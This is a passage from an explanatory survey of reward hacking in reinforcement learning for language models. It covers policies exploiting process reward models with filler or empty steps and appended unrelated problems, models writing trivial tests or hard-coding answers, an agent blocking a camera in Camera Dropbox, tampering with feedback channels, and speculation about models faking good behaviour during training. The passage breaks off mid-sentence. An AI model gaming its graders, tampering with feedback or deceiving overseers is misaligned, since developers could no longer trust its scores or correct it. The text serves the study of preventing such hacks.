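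On the tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much as one trained to reason, or more. Supervising the written steps on such tasks might improve the text without changing how the model gets its answers. Yu and colleagues raised both measures by fine-tuning the model on a few good solutions before reinforcement learning, or by rewarding the measures directly, which did not reduce accuracy. But in general, pressure on visible reasoning can also make it less informative about how a model reached its answer.

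## What happens when a model is trained to maximise step scores?

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to choose among finished solutions. Developers can also build such a model into training, so that it scores each step the policy writes and the policy learns to raise the scores. The simplest way is to add the step scores to the reward for a correct answer, as Gao, Xu and colleagues did in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). Leaving out a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the return for a solution with $K$ steps is

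$$G = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + c \cdot \text{Correct}$$

Here $r_k$ is the process reward model's score for step $k$, between 0 and 1, and Correct is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues set the weights to $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 5$, so six extra steps that score 0.9 each add more reward than a correct answer.

Before this training, the small model solved 24.9% of the problems in a standard maths test. Training it on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and later fell further. The model had learned to write many short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", and eventually steps that contained a single word or an emoji. Some of these steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score raises the return, which reached 146 for one response.

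### The sum and the minimum

Suppose a process reward model scores four responses to the earlier problem about egg cartons. Filler such as "Let us read the question carefully" contains no mistakes, so it scores 0.95.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| The same solution after six filler steps | 0.95 six times, then 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
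| Wrong solution after six filler steps | 0.95 six times, then 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| One filler sentence and no solution | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded wrong solution far above the short correct one, even with an extra point for a correct answer. Taking the minimum score doesn't reward length and ranks the wrong solution last, but it gives the highest score to the filler sentence, which makes no claim that could be wrong. Adding a point for a correct answer to the minimum would rank the correct solutions first, if the designer can check answers.

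Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed training on the minimum, in a method they call PURE. If $w$ is the worst of a solution's $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. (In practice, they used a weighted sum that comes close to this.)

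The choice between sum and minimum also affects which steps training reinforces. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a flawed solution has three steps of general thinking followed by six steps of work on the problem. Their process reward model gave the wrong steps negative scores. With summed scores and no baseline, the thinking steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six working steps had negative advantages, even two that had scored well, because errors came after them. Training would therefore teach the policy to think about the problem without solving it. With the minimum, all nine steps had negative advantages, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

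They tested both methods on about 8,000 maths problems, using a process reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. A 7-billion-parameter maths model trained with summed scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

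With the minimum, the same model reached an average of about 49%, compared with 48% for one trained only on verified answers. It needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark, although scoring every response also takes computation. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from a single benchmark, but combining the two also gave the best results on the other two models, by 2 to 4 points. These figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they leave out any later decline.

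Gao and colleagues had earlier limited the total in other ways. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add to the return. Delta, which Forbes and colleagues later tested, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's. As in potential-based shaping, most terms cancel, leaving only the first step's score. With both methods, the small model solved 31.4% of the test problems, compared with 30.6% without step scores, so limiting the total prevented the damage, but the step scores added little.

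### Hacks that survive the minimum

In every run where Cheng and colleagues relied on step scores alone, the policy eventually learned to exploit the minimum step score too. The 7-billion-parameter model did so at training step 270. Its step scores rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and it began to answer maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without seeing what comes next. A polite remark contains no error, so it can score well even though no solution follows.

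A different hack came from the baseline. In one version of the method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from every step, so a ten-step response lost ten times as much as a one-step response. The policy learned to write a single very long step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to check. They avoided this by applying the baseline to each token (a word or part of a word) instead of each step.

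Rewarding verified answers stopped the empty responses but didn't prevent every collapse. In a run that combined this reward with doubled step scores, long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers began to appear at training step 361. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed by step 365. The process reward model could have given the repetition low scores, but its training data contained no similar examples. Cheng and colleagues then used a repetition detector to withhold the reward for such answers, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

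### Splitting and merging steps

The policy writes the tags or line breaks that separate its steps, so it can change how often the process reward model scores it. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw policies exploit this in both directions. One of their rewards was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ is the number of steps marked correct, $n$ is the total number of steps, and $y$ is 1 if the reward model accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. This reward averages the step scores instead of adding them up, but extra steps can still raise it. A solution with two wrong steps out of 19 has 89% of its steps correct. If the policy splits the easy parts to make 39 steps, the share rises to 95%. In one of their examples, a solution did grow from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, as the policy broke simple additions into several calculations.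 *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) warns of the same weakness in a method that identifies steps by labels such as "Step 1".

Another of their rewards divided the score for each step by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, whereas a correct solution written as one step earned 1, so the policy put whole solutions into a single step. In *ExpRL* (2026), many responses also had only one step or none after training with step rewards and length clipping. The number of steps remained much more varied in a run without clipping, but that run also started from a different model.

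Scoring steps for accuracy can also reward a policy for saying nothing new. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence a score of 1 if it is faithful to a source text and −1 if it isn't. With this reward alone, models wrote accurate sentences that contributed nothing to the reasoning, so the method also penalises sentences that add no information to the most similar earlier one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that critiqued answers earned more process reward by repeating the same critique, while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

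### Flaws in the reward model

Rahman and colleagues also found a hack that didn't depend on the number of steps or how the scores were combined. In these runs, the policy received only one number per response, the reward model's final verdict. They compared three reward models. Two checked each step before giving a verdict, one with written explanations and one without. The third, an outcome model, gave only the verdict.

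All three reward models had the same flaw. The policy learned to follow its attempt at the assigned problem with an unrelated problem that it could already solve, and the reward model scored that one instead. With the two step-checking models, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on three maths benchmarks fell to near zero. With the outcome model, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed in the same way, so a 300-step experiment would not have revealed the flaw.

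All three policies received feedback equally often, so the frequency of feedback can't explain why the outcome model took longer to exploit. Differences between the reward models may explain it, or it may be chance. Rahman and colleagues closed the loophole by rejecting any response with more than one answer or with text after the answer. With this rule in place, the policy trained with the step-checking model that wrote explanations averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on verified answers.

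In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with step scores as the only reward. They used two publicly available process reward models to score the steps, and took the problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. They report that the policies earned rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

One process reward model from the Qwen family looks for the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This real training run matches the last row of the egg-carton table.

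The other, called Skywork, estimates the chance of eventual success at each step, so they used only the score for the last step. This time the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, they reworded its solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for it to have come mostly from sound reasoning.

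Neither reward in this experiment added up step scores, so summing can't be the cause. The difficulty of the problems probably made things worse, because a policy that almost never solves a problem gets little reward for genuine attempts. A better starting model might have taken longer to begin exploiting the reward.

A cleaner test of the scorer's errors requires an error-free scorer, which Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built for a narrow task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because the rules are a short program, another program can calculate exactly which features mattered.

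The same model was trained with the exact score and with several flawed ones, always with one score per explanation. With the exact score, the quality of its explanations for new sets of rules rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One flawed scorer checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite about eight features, including in one case where only three mattered. The flawed score ended at 0.940, while the true quality fell to 0.667. A scorer with random errors weakened learning but did not lead the model to add irrelevant features in this way.

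Training with the scorer that ignored irrelevant features gave worse results than training with the exact score in all ten replication runs, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. The task is far simpler than open-ended reasoning, but both scorers gave feedback equally often, so the padding must come from the scorer ignoring irrelevant features.

The way step scores are combined also matters. Cheng and colleagues used the same process reward model in two runs, but the run that summed its scores collapsed at training step 25, while the run that took their minimum lasted until step 270. The effect of scoring every step, on its own, is less clear. More frequent scoring gives the policy more chances to find a flaw in the scorer, but none of these experiments varied only the frequency of scoring.

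DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 but abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, it did so because steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge, and because a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining. DeepSeek's problems weren't limited to step scores, though. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training against a reward model for helpfulness also led to hacking and worsened performance on complex reasoning.

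### Scorers that hold out longer

"Inevitably" may be too strong. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model without human labels or known answers. They showed a language model several solutions at once, with steps marked correct or incorrect, and used the probability the model assigned to each mark to estimate where the first error was. They then trained the process reward model to find the most plausible error positions. For comparison, they trained a supervised version on the same solutions with human labels, and used both reward models with Cheng and colleagues' minimum.

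A 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps with the supervised version, and a smaller one collapsed after several hundred. Both completed all 532 steps with the unsupervised version without any sign of hacking. A general-purpose model hacked both versions, after about 30 steps with the supervised one and about 100 with the unsupervised one.

The hacks also differed. The general-purpose model wrote empty or meaningless responses with the supervised version, while with the unsupervised one it wrote a single correct opening step and stopped. For example, it scored 0.99 for a step explaining that an equation with an absolute value has two cases, though it solved neither.

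To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third version with ordinary supervised learning, but on labels produced by the unsupervised version. The policy no longer gave empty responses and instead wrote full solutions as one long step. The kind of hack seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, though it isn't clear which feature of the labels matters.

Accuracy doesn't explain the difference well. The unsupervised model averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Cheng and colleagues' model scored 57.5, yet their policy still hacked it at training step 270. The two experiments used different settings, but the result resembles Huang and colleagues' finding that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues also found that adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems, as Cheng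 and colleagues had done, did not always delay hacking, and in one case hacking began earlier.

### Fading out the step scores

Designers can also use step scores only at the start of training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a language model to edit film trailers over 50 updates. The agent inspected clips, chose and arranged them, and worked on cuts and sound. It received an outcome reward for the finished edit, and another language model scored each turn along the way. The advantage of turn $t$ in attempt $i$ was

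$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{step}}$$

where the last term compares the turn's score with scores for the same turn in other attempts at the task. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 throughout one run. In another, it was 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30.

| Training reward | Average score on new films | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off before finishing |
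|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and fixed step scores | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and fading step scores | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent did more of what the step scores rewarded, such as looking at footage and reasoning at length, but it often ran out of its allowance before delivering an edit. This happened even though each turn was credited only with its own step score, not with a sum of step scores across turns.

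Fading out the step scores mostly prevented this and gave the best overall result. The benefit came mainly from the task with the longest episodes, where it scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 for the outcome reward alone. On two of the other three tasks, the outcome reward alone did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues had seen the decline with a fixed weight before they chose when to fade the scores, so a designer with a new task might not know when to start.

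After update 30, the run with fading scores had the same training goal as the run with only an outcome reward. The early scores could affect which behaviours the policy had learned by then, but they no longer affected which behaviour scored best. For the coding agent, temporary scores for reproducing the bug and finding its cause might make honest repairs more common early in training, but overwriting the tests would still earn full marks after those scores had faded.

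## Does training on a short horizon prevent multi-step reward hacking?

The coding agent gets no reward for overwriting the tests until the episode ends, so training reinforces that command only because later rewards are credited to earlier actions. If the designer shortened the optimisation horizon to a single step, training would no longer reinforce an action for rewards that come later.

Training on a short horizon can only prevent reward hacking that takes more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking single-step when one undesired action earns a high reward, and multi-step when an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, at least two of which were necessary for the return but not enough on their own. Overwriting the tests is multi-step because the agent must also finish the episode before the grader runs them. A lone "{" that fools a judge is single-step,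 and so is redefining run_tests() within a single response, so a shorter horizon would not prevent either.

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so whether a hack counts as multi-step depends partly on the set-up. If the coding agent had to send all its commands as one script, without seeing any output in between, overwriting the tests would be a single-step hack.

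### Replacing foresight with approval

The reward for most useful actions also comes later. Opening the right file earns the coding agent no points immediately, so an agent with a one-step horizon needs another sign that the action was good. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 that agents could choose actions by how highly an overseer would rate them.

The essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

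Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by the less able of Arthur and Hugh. Christiano thought Hugh could make up for this by thinking for hours, using assistants and computers, or rating very small decisions. In return, mistakes should do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might pursue it as hard as it can and conceal the problem.

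The ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives −200 for crossing a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to 0.99 − 2 = −1.01. Arthur then waits, as long as Hugh penalises needless caution only slightly.

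Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In situation $s_i$, ordinary training aims for the action

$$\pi_{\text{ordinary}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Bigl( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Bigr] \Bigr)$$

while MONA aims for

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_i) = \arg\max_a \bigl( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \bigr)$$

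Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The approval replaces the sum of later rewards. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results, although Christiano had listed hindsight among the aids that Hugh might use.

A theorem describes which incentives MONA removes. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that training counts towards that action. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward. Under MONA, the action still affects later situations, but no later reward counts towards it, so the agent has no incentive to influence those situations. The agent still has an incentive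 to influence the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

### Frequent rewards can have a long horizon

MONA relies on feedback at every step, but giving feedback at every step doesn't shorten the horizon. When Cheng and colleagues trained policies on summed step scores, each step's return included the scores of all the steps after it. For the coding agent, the two choices combine as follows:

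| | Later rewards count towards earlier commands | Only a command's own reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | Training reinforces every command in a passing attempt, including the one that overwrites the tests | Training teaches the agent only about its last command |
| Reward for every command | Training reinforces commands that score well and commands that lead to later rewards, including overwriting the tests | Training reinforces only commands that score well when the agent issues them |

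MONA belongs in the bottom right. It scores each command by how useful it seems for the rest of the task. Many forms of process supervision belong in the bottom left. They reward an agent for a process that both looks good and produces a high final score, and a hidden shortcut can meet both conditions.

The horizon can change the outcome even when every reward stays the same. In the earlier three-state loop, the naive bonus made it worthwhile to do laps before going to the goal. An agent with a one-step horizon would skip the laps, because moving from C to the goal earns 11 points immediately, while going back to A loses 1.

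### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in Camera Dropbox, a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends if a box falls in while the view is clear. But the agent can block the view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

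Suppose an agent needs 8 steps to deliver one box honestly and 20 steps to block the camera and deliver two boxes. The designers actually value the first box at 1 point and the second at −1.

| Behaviour | Reward for boxes | Cost of steps | Return | Return under the true preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one box | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Block the camera, deliver two | 2 | 0.20 | 1.80 | −0.20 |

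An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so even the slowest successful hack returns 1.50, while an honest delivery returns at most 0.99. Without discounting, an agent that counts reward over the whole episode always does better by blocking the camera.

With a one-step horizon, pushing a box in front of the camera scores −0.01, the same as any other move that doesn't put a box in the hole, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the camera. It also gains nothing by pushing a box towards the hole, except on the last push, so it needs approval to learn the task.

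The researchers set the approval for each move to the expected return, from that point on, of a policy that delivers one box as intended. With 8 steps to go, a good move leaves 7, so its approval is 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. Adding the immediate reward of −0.01 gives 0.92. A move that starts pushing a box towards the camera might leave 9 steps, for an approval of 0.91 and a total of 0.90. Neither total includes the reward for the second box, which made blocking the camera worthwhile.

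Given this approval, an agent with a one-step horizon didn't learn to block the camera. The researchers also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and averaged ten runs each for ordinary training and MONA. The networks learned to block the camera under ordinary training and to make the intended delivery under MONA.

The approval was unrealistically good, since it came from a policy that already behaved as the designers wanted. But a version with no approval, though it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, avoided the hack better than a version with very noisy approval. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from the short horizon, while the approval makes the agent competent.

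A short horizon might prevent hacking only because the agent never tries the hack. If so, more exploration could undo the benefit. To test this, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new policy needed. MONA therefore changes which behaviour training reinforces, as well as what the policy is likely to try.

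### The same rewards for a language model

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests based on a description of the problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but the rating didn't include how much of the problem the tests covered. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

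Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the score that the code earned later. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests are equally correct and both get a rating of 0.9, which adds 0.09 to the reward because the ratings had a tenth of the weight of the code score. The code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.69 and the trivial ones with 1.09. MONA credits both with 0.09, so it doesn't reward the model for making the tests easier.

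In ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the training rewards but lower on separate, high-quality tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. That code would also have passed the trivial tests, but it is eight characters longer, which reduces the reward by 0.016 points under the length penalty. Further ordinary training led to an even simpler strategy, in which the code returned a constant.

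MONA got better results even though both models tried multi-step hacks during training. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer who writes incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe this instruction affected what it explored.

The same model also learned to accept or reject made-up loan applications. The designers didn't want the applicant's nationality to matter, but using it increased the reward in this dataset. The model's decisions came to depend on nationality under ordinary training but not under MONA.

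Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make multi-step hacking easy to observe. In another task, which they left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, but they ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent hacks that ordinary training would teach, but they don't measure how often ordinary training teaches them.

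### Longer horizons

A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. Training then counts the environment's rewards over the next few steps and adds an approval reward based on what should follow. Unlike discounting, this gives no weight to the environment's rewards beyond the horizon.

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking became more common as the horizon grew. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some intermediate horizons.

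Whether a horizon is safe depends on how long the hack takes. The researchers made a version with four partly see-through boxes and varied whether the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers who don't know about a loophole can't work out a safe horizon this way, so they would have to guess cautiously.

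A longer horizon doesn't always lead to a higher return. In a small example built to show this, an agent with a one-step horizon gets a return of 91, while one with a two-step horizon gets −91. An agent can also start a long hack by accident if the preparatory steps happen to be rewarded within its horizon. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

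### Approval based on outcomes

The protection also depends on how the overseer sets the approval. An overseer who asks whether the coding agent's third command, which replaces the tests, will help repair the bug should rate it poorly. But if a designer automates the rating by letting a frozen copy of the agent finish the episode and using the final score, overwriting the tests would receive an approval of about 3.5, and training would reinforce it despite the one-step horizon.

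Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of approval on the loan task. They rewarded the agent's first step with the score that a frozen model got by completing the task. The agent's decisions again came to depend on nationality. The agent no longer had a reason to cooperate with its later actions, but it could gain by influencing the frozen model.

They rank several ways of producing approval, from safest to least safe. The most cautious overseer imagines finishing the task themselves and judges whether the agent's action would help them do so. A less restrictive overseer assumes that the agent will carry on and judges whether the action seems useful, without seeing what the agent does next. The overseer could also consult a prediction market in which traders bet on the agent's final score. But traders who notice that the tests have changed would bet on a high score, because they earn money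 for being right, and the overseer might approve the command without knowing why the market predicts a high score. The least safe method is to replay the whole episode and use its actual rewards, which is the same as ordinary training.

The researchers tested only a few points on this scale, but the loan result rules out one shortcut, generating step scores automatically from final results instead of asking an overseer. Feedback based on outcomes may still help against single-step problems such as flattery, but it somewhat weakens protection against longer hacks.

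### A learned overseer

Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, started to explore this range in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). He first checked the original result against data that the MONA team had released, then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. The learned approval was the difference between two classifiers' outputs, the predicted probability of intended behaviour and the predicted probability of hacking.

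| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original team's data contain, but they don't independently repeat the training. The last row comes from a run of only 1,536 steps, which could be as few as 31 episodes at up to 50 steps each. The original experiments ran for about a million steps. Heath also ran most settings only once.

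An agent that rarely delivers a single box is unlikely to carry out a hack that requires two deliveries and a blocked camera. Heath acknowledges that the absence of hacking may just reflect how little the agent had learned. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the hack or neither. The learned approver had also been trained to recognise hacking, so the experiment doesn't test MONA's main intended benefit, preventing hacks that the overseer can't detect.

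### What an overseer has to foresee

Some of the strongest objections to this approach predate MONA. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set them out in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), which Farquhar and colleagues discuss in a post about their method.

Ngo points out that a designer can convert any one-step score into an ordinary reward with the same optimal behaviour. If $M(s, a)$ is the score for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the equivalent reward is

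$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. In the Camera Dropbox example, a good move with 8 steps to go scored 0.92, and the best move after it scores 0.93. Without discounting, the equivalent reward is 0.92 − 0.93 = −0.01, which is just the original cost of a step. An agent trained on these rewards over the whole episode would have the same best policy as one trained myopically on the approval. Ngo concludes that a short horizon has no inherent safety advantage.

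The mathematics is right, but the conversion changes the reward as well as the horizon. The converted reward would no longer make it worthwhile to block the camera, so it differs from the flawed reward the designer started with. MONA's experiments with language models kept the flawed rewards and changed only the horizon, and this changed what the models learned. The equivalence does show that a short horizon is no safer than the approval that comes with it, which fits the loan experiment with outcome-based approval.

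Ngo also argues that judging actions by their predicted consequences is much harder than waiting to see what happens. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary designer can wait for the reply and reward or penalise the agent based on it, but a myopic overseer has to rate the email before anyone has answered. Similarly, a designer can train a program to play Go with only a rule for who won, but an overseer who rates every move needs to understand why each move is good.

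Farquhar and colleagues largely accept this. They think MONA would have found it difficult or impossible to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. But MONA can still do better than the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the return an expert would expect to achieve after each action, a perfectly trained MONA policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. It chooses the best action at each step on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards, whereas a policy that imitates the expert only matches what the expert does. MONA can also do better because judging an action is often easier than coming up with it.

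Whether MONA hurts performance depends on how accurately the reward measures it. In the coding experiment, the training reward was flawed, so MONA earned less of it but wrote better programs. With an accurate reward, such as winning at Go, earning less would mean performing worse. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended it for more capable systems whose hacks people might be unable to notice.

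Ngo also objects that an agent could manipulate its overseer even if the overseer judges one step at a time. Suppose an agent writing a novel one paragraph at a time plans to include persuasive propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph belongs to a good novel, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda and may be swayed by it. Ngo argues that a prediction too vague to have this effect will also be too vague to guide an agent through work that depends on details, such as building a rocket.

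The loan result supports the first half of this argument, since approval that accurately reflected later outcomes brought the hack back. The second half is less certain. An overseer could judge the paragraph by whether they can see a good way to continue the story, without predicting how the agent would continue it. The agent would then not learn plans that the overseer couldn't imagine, but many useful tasks may not require such plans.

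### Hacks within a single step

MONA doesn't remove the incentive for single-step hacks, and some appeared in the coding experiment. Farquhar and colleagues report that the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test case and returned the expected answer. Hard-coding ten answers takes a lot of text, so the length penalty made it a poor strategy. If each answer took 40 characters, the penalty for ten would be 0.8 points. With a smaller penalty, MONA could have reinforced hard-coding.

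Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful, because one action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead its overseer or affect the world. This depends on the size of the steps. A 10,000-line program written in one response is a single step, and an overseer could easily miss something in it. They recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and small enough that no single step can do unacceptable damage. This could severely restrict very capable systems.

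A model can exploit many of the loopholes described earlier within one response, and preventing that requires a better grader. A short horizon is more useful for long tasks, in which early actions can affect how the grader scores later ones.

### Long-term behaviour from other sources

The theorem about control incentives describes what MONA rewards, but a policy may also have learned to pursue long-term aims elsewhere. Language models learn from text written by people who plan ahead, and developers usually train them in other ways too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reason about its goals and choose an action that commits it to a longer plan, even though MONA doesn't reward this. Developers may also add long-term incentives, for example by keeping the models that achieve the best results over months of use.

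The approval itself could contribute to multi-step reward hacking. It rewards actions for being useful later, so a policy may learn to think about distant consequences to predict what the overseer will approve. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term planning make a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

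An agent that cares only about its own immediate reward might still give up some of it to benefit an agent in another episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. One ends the episode and gives the agent 1 point. The other takes 1 point from it but gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. If every agent presses the second button, each ends up with 9 points, provided another episode follows. An agent that doesn't know which episode it is in might therefore press the second button. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know whether it is in training or in use could have a reason to deceive.

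None of these possibilities has come up in MONA's experiments, which used small environments and short tasks. The policy that unlearned camera-blocking under MONA was blocking the camera during training, where doing so scored worse than an honest delivery. If a policy behaves well throughout training and pursues a long-term aim only afterwards, MONA has no bad behaviour to correct.

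## Does judging a different action from the one taken prevent tampering?

A policy trained on a one-step horizon can still gain by tampering, which means changing the mechanism that produces or carries the feedback. Suppose an overseer rates each of the coding agent's commands, and the ratings reach the training system through a file that the agent can edit. An honest command gets a rating of 1. Another command does nothing for the repair and gets a rating of 0, but it makes the file add 10 to the next rating that passes through. If the rating arrives after the command has run, the training system reads 10 for the useless command and 1 for the honest one. Ignoring later rewards doesn't prevent this tampering, because its reward comes immediately.

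Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general version of this. If a tampering action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and no honest action has an expected reward above some $r$ below 1, then tampering is better by at least $1 - r$. This holds for every discount factor below 1, including 0, which myopic training uses.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to remove this reward. At each step, the agent samples one action to execute and, independently, another for the overseer to judge. Training updates the policy only on the judged action. The tampering command can still add 10 to a rating, but that rating may well be for a different command.

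### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning assumes that nothing the agent does can interfere with its feedback. *REALab* (2020) drops this assumption in what it calls a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. In situation $s$, the agent executes an action $a$ and submits a query $k$, which here is also an action. The overseer's true approval of the query is $\delta(s, k)$. Executing $a$ leads to a new situation $s'$, and the training system receives

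$$\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s, k))$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. In ordinary training, the query is always the executed action.

If $c$ can be anything, learning is impossible. An agent whose every rating turns into a 5 can't learn what the overseer thinks. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) credits the general result to a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues, which suggested richer data about the reward channel as a way out. Uesato and colleagues instead restrict the corruption to

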